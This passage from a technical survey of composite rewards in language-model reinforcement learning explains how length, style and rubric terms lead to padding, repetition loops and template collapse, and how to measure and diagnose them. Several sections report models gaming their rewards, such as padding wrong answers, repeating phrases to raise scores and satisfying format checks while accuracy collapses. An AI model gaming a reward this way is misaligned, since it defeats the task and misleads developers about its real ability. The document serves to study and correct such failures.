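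The evidence for discounting the repetition penalty is weaker. A factor of 0.999 gave the best results on three benchmarks, but no discounting did best on AIME 2024, with 5.0% against 4.6%. That difference is small: the team sampled 16 answers to each of the 30 problems, so it amounts to 24 correct answers out of 480 instead of 22. More importantly, the factor of 0.99 used in the main experiments did worse than no discounting on three of the four benchmarks. The table supports keeping the two factors separate, but not making the penalty as local as possible.

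### The same problem in a medical model

Adly, Samy and Fawzy (2025) adopted the cosine reward in *Gazal-R1* for a 32-billion-parameter model that answers multiple-choice medical questions. They trained it with GRPO, using groups of four answers and a limit of 4,096 tokens.

Adly and colleagues had first tried a penalty for overlong answers. It cut the average length from 1,428 tokens to 245, and the average ended at 465. Some of the short answers were poorly written or contained apparent fabrications, and the model later stopped giving enough detail. They then switched to the cosine reward, and answers gradually grew longer again. They interpret the growth as more thorough reasoning, but they also report that the model began repeating phrases to raise its reward. At least some of the growth was therefore padding, though they do not measure how much.

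In the original experiment, length could raise a wrong answer's reward by ten times as much as it could lower a correct answer's. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group, which cancels that difference in groups whose answers are all wrong or all correct. If only length varies, all-wrong groups push toward longer answers about as strongly as all-correct groups push toward shorter ones. Hard problems still encourage padding, but the endpoint values no longer determine the balance between these groups.

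Adly and colleagues responded by adding a repetition penalty. It splits the answer into overlapping runs of three words and compares the number of different runs with the total. If too many runs are repeats, the whole answer loses points. The training library Swift offers a similar penalty that also uses runs of three words by default. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) uses a similar ratio, with a penalty that grows linearly once the ratio passes a threshold.

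A ratio measures how much of the whole answer is repetitive, while the token-level penalty of Yeo and colleagues applies to each repeated passage. For example, a ten-word phrase written five times in a row contains 48 runs of three words, of which only ten are different, so 79% are repeats. If the same passage appears in an answer with 2,000 other words and no other repetition, the share falls to about 2%, which could easily be below the threshold. The token-level penalty for the passage would be the same in both cases, assuming one token per word.

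A penalty on repeated three-word runs can also lower the score for ordinary language. A medical explanation may need to name a disease many times, and longer texts reuse more short phrases. With a similar penalty, *HAPO* (2025) reports shorter answers but lower accuracy. GRPO also spreads the deduction over every token in the answer, so useful sentences are penalized as much as repeated ones.

Training remained unstable even with the penalty. Around step 526, the model put asterisks around nearly every word, added meaningless phrases, and reasoned less coherently, though it later recovered. The penalty applies to repeated three-word phrases, so it may miss repeated asterisks and filler.

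The final model scored 0.2 to 2.3 points higher than before reinforcement learning on three of four medical benchmarks and 0.4 points lower on the fourth. The report gives neither the endpoint values of the cosine reward nor a comparison without it, so these results do not show how much the cosine reward or the repetition penalty contributed.

### A length reward that peaks halfway

A reward for length does not always increase repetition. Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, trained models on mathematics without checking whether their answers were correct. One term gave a point if the answer contained a box with a valid mathematical expression. The other scored length, with its maximum at half the limit of 3,072 tokens. If x is the length as a share of the limit and k is the position of the peak, the length score is

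1 − (1 − x/k)² up to the peak, and 1 − 2 × ((x − k)/(1 − k))² beyond it

An answer in the wrong format could never receive a positive total, however good its length. With k = 0.5, the combined rewards are:

| Share of the limit | Tokens | Valid format | Invalid format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 768 | 1.75 | 0 |
| 50% | 1,536 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 75% | 2,304 | 1.50 | 0 |
| 100% | 3,072 | 0 | −1 |

These two terms worked surprisingly well. The table compares them with ordinary training on correctness, using average accuracy on AIME 2024, MATH500 and AMC 2023:

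| Model | Before | Correctness | Format only | Format and length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1% | 43.1% | 41.0% | 43.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6% | 53.0% | 51.6% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2% | 64.5% | 62.6% | 62.7% |
| OctoThinker-8B (Llama) | 18.7% | 38.7% | 30.4% | 35.7% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3% | 13.1% | 13.2% | 13.7% |
| Mathstral-7B (Mistral) | 23.6% | 32.9% | 27.7% | 31.8% |

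Rewarding format and length matched or beat rewarding correctness in three models and came within three points in the other three. The largest lead, in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because more than half of it comes from solving two more of the 30 AIME problems.

The models could improve without a correctness reward because they could already solve many of the problems. With 64 attempts per problem, the 7-billion-parameter model found the answer to 63.3% of the AIME problems before training and 66.7% after. Xin and colleagues conclude that training mainly helped the model use knowledge it already had, and they expect little gain for models without it.

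At the start, this model's answers were highly repetitive, mostly because it wrote the answer box repeatedly. After about 15 training steps, repetition had fallen sharply, and it stayed low. The same happened when the reward was correctness alone, so the length term did not cause the improvement. The model had learned to give its answer properly, which both rewards required. The length term then encouraged longer answers. They grew by 14% between steps 30 and 100, but repetition did not return to its initial level.

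### Why the results differ

The position of the peak is probably one reason. Under the cosine reward, a wrong answer gains from padding until just before the limit. Under the reward that Xin and colleagues tested, it gains nothing beyond half the limit and soon begins to lose. To test the effect of the peak's position, they moved only the peak. Average accuracy stayed between 55.4% and 57.4% for peaks from 40% to 80% of the limit. With the peak at the limit, answers quickly approached the maximum length and the software cut them off. A reward that added length, as a share of the limit, to correctness had a similar effect, with 52.9% of answers truncated by step 54. With the peak at 10%, answers kept shrinking and accuracy eventually fell.

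The second difference is that this length reward ignores correctness, so the model gains as much from padding its answers to easy problems as to hard ones. Under the cosine reward, it gains most from padding on problems it cannot solve. The model still has some incentive to pad here, because it can increase its reward by lengthening any validly formatted answer shorter than 1,536 tokens.

The format rule also matters, because the length reward is positive only when the format is valid. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports that a trillion-parameter model trained with too loose a format rule gave its answer and then continued with endless garbled text, so length rose quickly while the reward stayed flat. A stricter rule stopped this. Xin and colleagues' rule allows text after the answer, so in their experiment the length term had to discourage it.

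These explanations are uncertain because the two studies differ in more than the reward. Yeo and colleagues used PPO, a limit more than four times as high, and a model that had already learned to write long reasoning. Their published settings imply about 960,000 sampled answers over the whole run, compared with about 100,000 in 100 steps of the format-and-length experiment. Repetition appeared in their run only after enough training, so a longer run with the format-and-length reward might have produced it too.

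Xin and colleagues report that on difficult problems the model sometimes kept switching between approaches, repeating phrases as it did so. They consider this a possible way of exploiting the length reward. In one example, the problem required a nonzero value of x. The model set up an equation whose only solution was zero, identified the conflict, wrote that it would solve the equation step by step again, and repeated the same calculation.

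## Repetition from judges, style rewards and the model itself

Models also repeat themselves when no reward term measures length. A judge may overlook repeated wording, or a style score may happen to favor a particular word. Language models fall into loops even without reinforcement learning, so repetition after training does not always come from the reward.

### A judge that overlooks repeated wording

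A story has no reference answer that a program could check, so developers often give a judge a rubric, a list of criteria such as a coherent plot or believable characters. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) writes the reward as a weighted sum of the scores on each criterion, so a rubric is itself a composite reward. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt and labeled each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The software can add up separate scores for the criteria, or the judge can read the whole rubric and give one overall score, in which case the developer cannot inspect how the judge weighs the criteria.

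In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) used an overall score to train Qwen3-4B to write short stories. The score rose almost to its maximum, but the stories stopped improving within a few hundred steps. The table compares this training with the team's own method. A win means that GPT-5.2 judged the trained model's story better than the untrained model's. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.

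| Model | N-gram repetition score | Wins | Final entropy as a share of initial entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-4B | 11.51 | – | – |
| Overall rubric score | 13.58 | 57.5% | 73% |
| Rubric Curriculum RL | 7.52 | 73.9% | 93% |

Motwani and colleagues attribute the rise in repetition to a judge that is insensitive to redundant wording. This is plausible, since none of their 13 criteria explicitly covers repeated wording, but they did not test it, for example by adding repeated phrases to a story and scoring it again. Insensitivity alone also would not explain the rise, because the judge would neither penalize nor reward repetition. The fall in entropy suggests that the model concentrated its probability on phrasings that scored well and so used them more often, which an insensitive judge would not penalize.

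Some stories also contained stray non-English tokens. In the published example, a string of underscores and symbols replaces the length of time a reporter has covered small-town oddities. The team calls this reward hacking, but does not report how many stories had such tokens or show that the symbols raised the score. The judge may have ignored them.

### Comparing stories on one criterion at a time

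Rubric Curriculum RL replaces the overall score with comparisons:

1. The model writes eight stories for a prompt.
2. A frozen copy of the untrained model compares the stories in pairs, on one criterion at a time.
3. A story's score on that criterion is the share of the other seven stories that it beats.
4. The software adds up the scores on all the criteria in use, multiplied by their weights.

Training starts with a single criterion, whether the story follows the prompt, and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half of the weight, and the older ones share the rest equally. With five criteria, the newest has a weight of 0.5 and the others have 0.125 each.

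The comparisons address the problem of scores reaching their maximum, because they still produce a winner when nearly every story gets a high overall score. The schedule addresses overtraining on a fixed target. When the team trained models on only one criterion, scores on that criterion kept improving, but overall story quality peaked after about 100 steps and then declined.

Comparisons improved story quality more than the schedule did. A model trained with comparisons and all the criteria from the start won 69.6% of the time against the untrained model, while one trained with the schedule and absolute scores won 55.7%. The order of the criteria did not seem to matter, since three random orders did as well as the planned one or better. The team reports repetition only for the three models in the table, so it is unclear which part of the method reduced it. Repetition fell without a stronger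 judge, a criterion for repetition or a loss of quality. Three professional annotators preferred the new stories to the untrained model's 70.5% of the time.

### A style reward that favored goblins

After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI noticed this in November 2025 while checking for verbal tics, after users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. The increases did not seem alarming at the time.

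The words became even more common with GPT-5.4, and the company traced them to "Nerdy", a personality that users could select and that came with instructions to use language playfully. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the word appeared about 78 times as often per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

The instructions explained only part of this. OpenAI also took answers that models had written during reinforcement learning and compared those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy style tended to score answers containing either word higher. Differences between tasks cannot explain this result, because the compared answers were to the same task.

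Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in answers generated without those instructions. The same network produces both kinds of answer, so an update that makes a word more likely in one setting can also make it more likely in the other.

Reusing the model's answers as training data can reinforce such a habit. Some of the playful answers that earned high rewards contained the word, and when developers fine-tune the model on such answers, it learns to write the word more often. Its next answers then supply more examples. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality and still mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4. This is consistent with the fine-tuning data reinforcing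 the habit, but OpenAI does not separate that effect from direct transfer during reinforcement learning.

OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward that favored creature words and filtered the words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning goblins to Codex, its coding agent. The company gives no figures for a model trained after all these changes.

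The problem came from one reward term, the Nerdy score, rather than from how the rewards were weighted. The score gave extra credit for something it was not meant to measure, and it would have done so even as the only reward.

The other terms in a composite reward offer little protection against a habit like this. A goblin in a metaphor does not make an answer wrong or break its format, so the model can collect the extra style points without losing points elsewhere. If training divides by the group's standard deviation, giving the style term a small weight may not help when the answers tie on everything else, as in Wang's household simulation. The problem is also not visible in the total reward. OpenAI contrasts the goblins with faults that show up as a falling test score or a spike in a training measure, and it found the responsible term only by examining how individual rewards scored the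 same answers.

### Stock phrases without a style reward

Answers can become more alike even when the reward depends only on verifiable results. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a version trained with GRPO. In 16 answers to an AIME problem, the base model used 15.6 different openings on average, while the trained model used 3.2 and typically began with "Alright, I have this problem". The trained model also wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 for the base model.

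A model's solutions can also become less varied. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026), Qwen2.5-3B solved 73 of 128 programming prompts in more than one way before training with Dr. GRPO, and as few as 22 afterward.

When GRPO reinforces a solution, it can also reinforce an opening phrase or a pointless paragraph that came with it. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that training selects among reasoning patterns the model already has. In an artificial task, models learned to match each type of problem with the pattern that suited it. When 50%, 75% or 90% of the training problems were of one type, its pattern appeared in about the same share of answers. A pattern can therefore become common because it suits most of the training problems, even if no reward term favors it directly.

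### Loops that form during generation

Language models produced loops within an answer before these training methods existed. In 2020, *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, by Holtzman and colleagues, drew wide attention to the problem by showing that text becomes generic and repetitive when a model keeps choosing highly probable words. According to Pipis and colleagues, the problem became less severe as models grew and their fine-tuning data improved. It then returned with reasoning models, whose training data contains many examples of restating and backtracking.

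Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token, and at zero the model always writes the most probable one. At that setting, two Qwen models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 produced loops in many of their AIME answers: 76% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 37% for the 32-billion-parameter one. QwQ-32B looped in 4% of its answers, while OpenThinker3-1.5B, which had learned from it, looped in 30%. A student that had copied its teacher perfectly would loop no more than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues attribute much of the looping to errors in learning.

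One such error makes restating look safer than moving on. Suppose the teacher takes the next step 70% of the time and restates a known fact 30% of the time. If the student cannot tell which of five possible next steps is right, it divides the 70% among them and gives each 14%. Restating keeps its 30% and becomes the most probable choice. In general, if p is the probability of restating and n is the number of steps the student confuses, restating wins whenever

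p > (1 − p)/n

The team trained a small model on an artificial path-finding task with these numbers. At zero temperature, the model kept returning to the start and found the goal in 5.5% of cases, compared with 20% for guessing.

A different error makes a model retry the same failed approach. In another version of the task, the training examples followed one of five paths at random, but the model was slightly more likely to take some paths than others. Its first choice was the same in 80% of consecutive visits to the junction. At zero temperature it reached the goal 44% of the time, and adding some randomness raised this to about 99%.

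Once a loop begins, each repetition can make the next one more likely. In the first task, the team produced this effect by turning one in every thousand training examples into an endless loop. At a low temperature, the average number of returns to the start rose from about 6 to 34.

Raising the temperature breaks many loops but does not correct what the model has learned. In a harder variant of the path-finding task, the model's paths at a temperature of 1 were still 2.7 times as long as a perfect learner's. Software can instead lower the probability of tokens that have already appeared, but *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) found that a strong penalty damaged other text. In one model, 22 of 30 attempts to write a program ran to the maximum length with increasingly broken syntax, and a standard refusal became "I cannot help with thus".

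Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (July 2026) describes a more targeted correction that changes only the token that starts the first repeat. The company's software finds loops in a model's answers, collects up to 20 plausible alternatives to that token, and trains the model to prefer them at that point. On difficult math and programming prompts, the share of looping answers fell from 10.2% to 1.4% in an early version of LFM2.5-2.6B and from 22.9% to 1% in Qwen3.5-4B. Both models also scored better on benchmarks, but training for too long often created new loops.

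### Did training add the loops or remove them?

Reinforcement learning can strengthen or weaken a model's existing tendency to repeat itself. An endless loop normally earns no correctness reward, so training discourages it whenever another answer sampled for the same prompt is correct. But if successful answers contain restatements and self-corrections, training reinforces those too. Training may also fail to discourage many loops, because they are less common at the temperature usually used for sampling in training than at the low temperatures some users choose.

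Running the same prompts through the model before and after reinforcement learning, with the same temperature and length limit, shows which effect was larger:

| Model and training | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning, light reinforcement learning | loops on AIME at zero temperature | 43% | 45% |
| Phi-4-reasoning, light reinforcement learning | statement loops on problems that provoke them | 13.4% | 12.0% |
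| Qwen3-8B, ordinary rubric reward | signs of looping on AIME | 56.8% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, rubric reward for each step | signs of looping on AIME | 56.8% | 26.5% |
| LFM2.5-1.2B, reward with a repetition penalty | loops on representative prompts | 4.32% | 0.36% |

Two studies, by Pipis and colleagues and by Duan and colleagues, found little change in Phi-4's looping after reinforcement learning, though they used different problems and different definitions of a loop. Most of the model's looping therefore existed before that training.

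The Qwen3-8B results in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) show why one measure of repetition is not enough. The paper counts an answer as looping if it has more than 20 self-correction phrases, starts again at step 1, repeats step headings, or has more than 10% duplicate paragraphs. Training with the ordinary rubric reward lowered the share of looping answers but raised the average number of self-correction phrases from 0.9 to 25.4 per answer. Scoring each step separately lowered the share of looping answers further, with an average of 14.8 self-correction phrases per answer.

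The meaning of the combined rate also changed during training. Before training, answers with signs of looping were more accurate than the others (25.9% against 16.1%), so some of the repetition may have been harmless. After training with the ordinary rubric reward, they were much less accurate than the others (24.2% against 53.4%).

LFM2.5-1.2B has the lowest final looping rate, but most of the improvement came before reinforcement learning. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* (January 2026) reports that 14.98% of answers looped after the model was trained on example answers. Training on pairs of better and worse answers then reduced the rate to 4.32%. The pairs were drawn from the model's own answers to each prompt, five written with random sampling and one at zero temperature. If any of them looped, a looping answer became the worse example even if a judge had scored it highly, so that training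 would not favor repetition the judge had missed. Reinforcement learning with a penalty on repeated n-grams then removed most of the remaining loops. Liquid AI gives no results without the penalty, so how much the penalty contributed is unknown.

The effect of reinforcement learning on repetition should be measured against the model immediately before that training. On Duan and colleagues' problems, 10.4% of Qwen3-8B's answers contained statement loops, compared with 1.7% for its base model. But Qwen3-8B also had other training after the base stage, so reinforcement learning did not necessarily cause the increase. In the Phi-4 family, the ordinary model looped very little, and the looping appeared after training on another model's reasoning, before any reinforcement learning.

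## How to detect an imbalance and find its cause

Comparing a model's answers before and after reinforcement learning shows whether they became longer or more repetitive, but not which part of the training was responsible. The total reward does not identify the cause either. Training is designed to raise it, so it can rise even while the answers get worse, as it did with Verma's search agent. Developers therefore need to measure the answers separately from the reward and run tests that change one thing at a time.

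### What to measure

The first step is to save the score from every reward term for every answer. Verma recommends one record per answer, with the full text, the total reward, each term's score, and notes on whether the answer was correct, reached the length limit or had a format the software couldn't read. The record should also include the version of the reward code, so that developers can rescore old answers after changing the code.

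These records are enough to calculate most of the following measures. The last one needs a separate set of problems.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Average of term k | sum of rₖ over all answers / number of answers |
| Term k's share of the variance | wₖ × Cov(rₖ, R) / Var(R), within a group |
| Mean length | total tokens / number of answers |
| Maximum length | tokens in the longest answer |
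| Truncated share | answers that reach the length limit / all answers |
| Repeated n-gram share | 1 − (distinct n-grams / all n-grams) |
| Longest repeated substring ratio | length of the longest passage that occurs at least twice / length of the answer |
| Correlation of reward with length | Cov(L, R) / (σ_L × σ_R), among equally correct answers |
| Held-out score | separate problems solved / separate problems attempted |

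A term's share of the variance measures how much it contributes to the differences in total reward between answers, which can be far from what its weight suggests. The shares add up to 100%. In the example of four answers, the covariance with the total is 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 for style and 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25 for correctness. Dividing each by the variance of the total, 4.25, gives style a share of 106% and correctness a share of −6%. A negative share means that answers with a higher score on that term tended to get a lower total. In groups that tie on correctness, the auxiliary terms account for all the variance, so it helps to report those groups separately.

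Developers should measure the correlation between reward and length only among equally correct answers. Right answers are often shorter than wrong ones, so a reward for correctness alone would otherwise seem to favor short text. One prompt usually provides too few answers for a reliable figure, so developers can take each correct answer's length and reward, subtract the averages for correct answers to the same prompt, and pool the results across prompts. They can then do the same for wrong answers. The two correlations should stay separate because some rewards, such as Yeo and colleagues' cosine curve, favor short correct answers and long wrong ones, and these effects would partly cancel in a single correlation.

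The held-out set needs enough problems for its score to show the differences that matter. With n problems and an accuracy of p, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). At 50% accuracy, the margin is 4.4 percentage points for 500 problems and 3.1 for 1,000.

### Counting repeated text

An answer of T words contains T − n + 1 runs of n words. Suppose a model writes "so x is 2" three times in a row. The 12 words contain 10 three-word runs, but only four are distinct: "so x is", "x is 2", "is 2 so" and "2 so x". The repeated share is 1 − 4/10, or 60%.

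Xin and colleagues used the longest repeated substring ratio to track repetition when they rewarded format and length. In the example above, the longest repeated passage has eight words (a ratio of 67%) if the two copies may overlap, and four words (33%) if they may not. Results are comparable only if they use the same overlap rule.

The n-gram share and the substring ratio respond to different kinds of repetition. Suppose one 1,000-word answer repeats a 100-word paragraph once, and another uses the same four-word phrase 50 times in different sentences. If neither contains other repetition, each has 98 repeats among its 998 three-word runs, or 9.8%. But the longest repeated passage makes up 10% of the first answer and only 0.4% of the second.

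Both measures can miss paraphrase. "So x is 2, hence x equals 2, x must be 2" also has 12 words and states the same fact three times, but its ten three-word runs are all different, so its repeated share is zero. The measures also commonly flag correct code and algebra, which reuse the same variable names, syntax and expressions from line to line. Measuring the starting model's answers to the same prompts, or a set of reference solutions, shows how much repetition is normal for the task.

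To detect repetition across answers, developers need to look at many answers together. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a language model reads batches of answers and rates two faults from 0 to 1: odd text, such as repeated tokens or nonsense, and templated writing, such as identical openings or closings. Nearly all the answers from the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, opened with "Unfortunately" followed by "I must inform you" or "I must disclose". Before relying on such a judge, developers should test it on answers with deliberately added repetition, since judges can overlook repeated wording.

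*RAGEN-2* describes a related problem, template collapse, in which a model's reasoning still varies between samples but no longer depends much on the prompt. Entropy doesn't reveal this because it measures only the variation for a given prompt. The paper instead estimates mutual information, a measure of how much the reasoning reveals about the prompt that produced it. Mutual information correlated much more strongly with final performance than entropy did.

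### Why averages mislead

Liu and colleagues' mathematics runs rewarded answers of up to 4,000 tokens. Under GRPO, the longest answers began to grow sharply after about 400 steps, but the average length score stayed close to its maximum, so the problem was not visible from the average alone. Under GDPO, the longest answers kept getting shorter.

The average could stay high because it covered so many answers. If the batch size of 512 counts prompts, each batch had 8,192 answers, and about 82 of them could exceed 4,000 tokens with the average still at 0.99. The term also gave zero to both an answer of 4,001 tokens and one of 8,000, the maximum in training. Mean length is not much more sensitive, since one answer growing from 4,000 to 8,000 tokens would raise it by only about half a token.

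The maximum length has the opposite weakness, because one unusual answer can determine it. The share of truncated answers and the length that 99% of answers stay below are both steadier. Separating problems by difficulty also helps. After GRPO, the 1.5-billion-parameter model exceeded 4,000 tokens in 1.5% of its answers on the MATH benchmark and in 10.8% on the harder AIME.

A metric can stay constant while the reason for it changes. In a small student experiment with Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic, all answers received the same reward in about 28% of groups throughout training. Early on, this was because every answer in these groups had the wrong format, but later it was because every answer was correct. Meanwhile, the share of answers without a result rose from 2% to 26%, nearly always because the model ran out of tokens.

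A flat training reward can also have several explanations. Verma interprets it together with the share of groups whose rewards are all equal and the held-out score:

- If few groups tie, he keeps training, because in his runs the reward lagged behind the model's actual ability by about 50 to 100 steps.
- If many groups tie and the held-out score is also flat, he changes the data, the reward or the grouping.
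- If many groups tie but the held-out score is improving, the model is still learning from the remaining groups.

### Keeping the evaluation separate from the reward

A held-out score can have the same flaws as the reward if both use the same scoring function. In 2026, a developer trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on 100 GSM8K problems with three rewards and measured format and accuracy separately. The accuracy reward accepted the right number anywhere in the answer, while the evaluation checked only the last number.

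| Reward | Format before | Format after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format only | 0.438 | 1.000 | 0.228 | 0.025 |
| Accuracy only | 0.390 | 0.062 | 0.258 | 0.335 |
| 70% accuracy, 30% format | 0.390 | 0.838 | 0.258 | 0.325 |

The format-only run was a complete success by its own reward, but the model lost almost all its ability to solve the problems. The developer points out that once every answer has the right format, the reward stops providing a useful signal. That could explain why accuracy never recovered, but not why it fell, because accuracy was already down to 0.060 at step 20, when the format score was still rising. The model may have stopped writing out its working, which a record of answer lengths would show. Each reward was tested in only one run, but the drop is too large to be sampling error in the evaluation.

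In Xin and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, a format reward raised accuracy. The format score improved in both cases, so distinguishing them required measuring accuracy separately.

The program that extracts the final answer can also create an apparent gain. In another of the small GSM8K runs, the reward gave credit for a correct number only if it was inside the required tags. By that rule, accuracy rose from 0.100 to 0.270. Most of the apparent gain came from using the tags. The share of answers in the right format rose from 0.417 to 0.890, while accuracy based on the last number in the answer rose only from 0.265 to 0.282.

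The length limit can have a similar effect. *A-RSI* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained models on questions about images, rewarding correctness and format and penalizing answers that reached the length limit. Such training can raise a test score just because more answers finish within the limit. The team therefore also evaluates models with a longer limit, corrects the scoring for format, and counts gains from newly finished answers separately from gains where the model had previously finished but answered incorrectly.

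### Tests that find the cause

The easiest tests use existing answers and require no training. Verma advises scoring a few handwritten answers that are right, wrong or nearly right before a training run, because a bug in the reward can look just like a failure to learn. For example, if a reward function returns no value, the training software may treat it as zero without a warning.

To check whether a reward encourages padding, developers can duplicate a paragraph or add filler to an answer without changing its result, then score both versions:

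δ = r(padded answer) − r(original answer)

The software library *reward-lens* (2026) automates this for reward models. Its length test compares an answer with a version that has the same content but is three to four times as long. Other tests change only the formatting or how confident the answer sounds. For reliable conclusions, it recommends at least 30 pairs for each kind of change and a confidence interval for the difference.

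With a composite reward, it is useful to calculate δ for each term as well as for the total, and separately for correct and wrong answers. Under Yeo and colleagues' cosine reward, δ is positive for wrong answers and negative for correct ones, so calculating it would have revealed the incentive to pad wrong answers before training began. If δ is close to zero, the reward does not directly encourage that kind of padding.

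Developers may not think of every change that a model could exploit, so they should also read the answers it writes during training. The most useful samples are the wrong answers with the highest total rewards and the correct answers with the lowest (D and A, respectively, in the example of four answers). The scores on the individual terms then show which terms produced each total.

Changing the length limit helps distinguish useful reasoning from runaway text. If a longer limit reduces truncation and raises accuracy, the old limit was too short. If answers simply grow to fill the new limit, as Verma saw when his search agent collapsed a second time, the limit was probably not the main problem. This test is best tried on a saved model first, because changing the limit during training can also change the reward, as it does with the cosine reward.

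Removing a term and training again is the most direct test of its effect, but it also takes the most compute. Setting the term's weight to zero while still recording its score shows whether the behavior continues without the reward. Lowering the weight may not reveal the term's effect, because GRPO's normalisation cancels the weight in groups where only that term varies. Removing one term may also change little if another term encourages the same behavior.

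The developer can train with the task reward alone. If answers still grow too long, the auxiliary terms are not needed to cause the problem, and the developer should examine how the software averages over tokens, the length limit and the rest of the code. Verma describes a bug in the training package veRL. When an answer has no end token, the software treats the padding after it as part of the answer, which distorts the update without causing an error message.

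Small differences between training runs can easily be due to chance. Verma estimates the number of runs needed for each version as

n ≈ 2σ² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / Δ²

σ is the standard deviation between repeated runs of the same version, and Δ is the difference to be detected. This number of runs gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level. Verma's results varied by about five points between runs, so detecting a five-point difference would take 16 runs per version, and a two-point difference would take nearly 100. Identifying a collapse like the one in Wang's household simulation takes far fewer.

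### A collapse without a clear cause

*Iteration 30. Solve RL Collapse* (2025), an entry in one developer's public project log, shows how difficult diagnosis can be in practice. The developer trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write programs that solve puzzles from ARC, a test of abstract reasoning. After about 5,000 steps, the model began to fill the limit of 1,024 tokens with repeated text, and the reward collapsed. The developer tried several changes:

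| Suspected cause | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The reward favored bad code that the software could read | Simpler reward | Still collapsed |
| The model could repeat tokens too easily | Lower probability for tokens already used | No reliable cure, and gibberish appeared |
| Truncated answers did not affect the update | Include them in training | No reliable cure |
| The model's weights had low numerical precision | Use higher precision | Still collapsed, but trained twice as fast |
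| The KL penalty was too weak | Increase it | Truncation started later |

Some combinations of the second and third changes prevented the collapse, but then the reward did not improve. The length limit was probably not the main cause either, since solutions needed about 400 tokens on average and only a few came close to 1,024.

With the simpler reward, the truncated answers contained gibberish instead of repeated n-grams. The developer suspected that the model got one token wrong and then could not continue coherently. A count of repeated n-grams could detect repetition but miss gibberish, while the share of truncated answers would rise in both cases.

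Some of the tests were also hard to interpret. The developer doubled the learning rate to make the collapse happen sooner. This saved time but could have introduced another cause of collapse. The plan to record truncated answers and count repeated n-grams came only after the first collapses, so the earliest signs were harder to reconstruct.

About a month later, the developer still had not found the cause. *Iteration 35. FP16 vs BF16* (2025) tested whether rounding errors in BF16, a common number format, were responsible. Runs with BF16 and with the more precise FP16 both collapsed. Neither run used a setting that lowers the probability of tokens already used, so that setting was not necessary for the collapse.

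### Symptoms, causes and tests

| Symptom | Likely cause | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|
| The total reward rises while the held-out score falls | Wrong answers earn auxiliary points | Read the highest-scoring wrong answers, then set the suspected term's weight to zero and retrain |
| The format score is near 1 and accuracy is near 0 | The model learned only the format, or the software misreads its answers | Check a sample of answers by hand |
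| The length score stays high while the longest answers grow | A few runaway answers barely affect the average | Plot the maximum length and truncated share, and read the longest answers |
| Only the wrong answers get longer | A length reward for wrong answers, or division by answer length | Pad wrong answers and rescore them; if the reward does not rise, divide by a constant and retrain |
| Repetition rises, and duplicating text raises the reward | A term that favors length | Calculate δ for each term, then retrain without the one responsible |
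| Repetition rises, but duplicating text does not raise the reward | Loops from earlier training, or a reward that overlooks repetition | Compare with the starting model at the same temperature and length limit |
| Accuracy improves only under a short length limit | More answers finish in time | Evaluate both models with a longer limit |
| The collapse continues with the task reward alone | The task reward itself, the training settings or the software | Restart from the same saved model and change one setting at a time |

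## Adjusting weights and adding penalties

Once a developer knows which reward term causes the padding or repetition, the smallest correction is to lower that term's weight or add a term that penalizes it directly. Both changes keep the weighted sum and take only a few lines of code, but their effects are hard to predict.

### Lowering the weight of a length reward

When Liu and colleagues rewarded DeepSeek-R1-7B for correct answers and for staying within 4,000 tokens, its accuracy on AIME fell. To protect accuracy, they lowered the weight of the length term and kept the weight of correctness at 1. Before training, the model solved 55.4% of the AIME problems, and 85.6% of its answers exceeded the limit. After training, the AIME results were:

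| Length weight | Accuracy, GRPO | Over 4,000 tokens, GRPO | Accuracy, GDPO | Over 4,000 tokens, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50.2% | 2.1% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| 0.75 | 51.2% | 2.5% | 54.4% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 52.1% | 2.3% | 53.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.25 | 53.3% | 4.9% | 54.7% | 3.9% |

Halving the weight had almost no effect on length. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly increased the share of long answers, but that share stayed far below the original 85.6%. Accuracy under GRPO rose by about three points, or about 15 of the 480 sampled answers.

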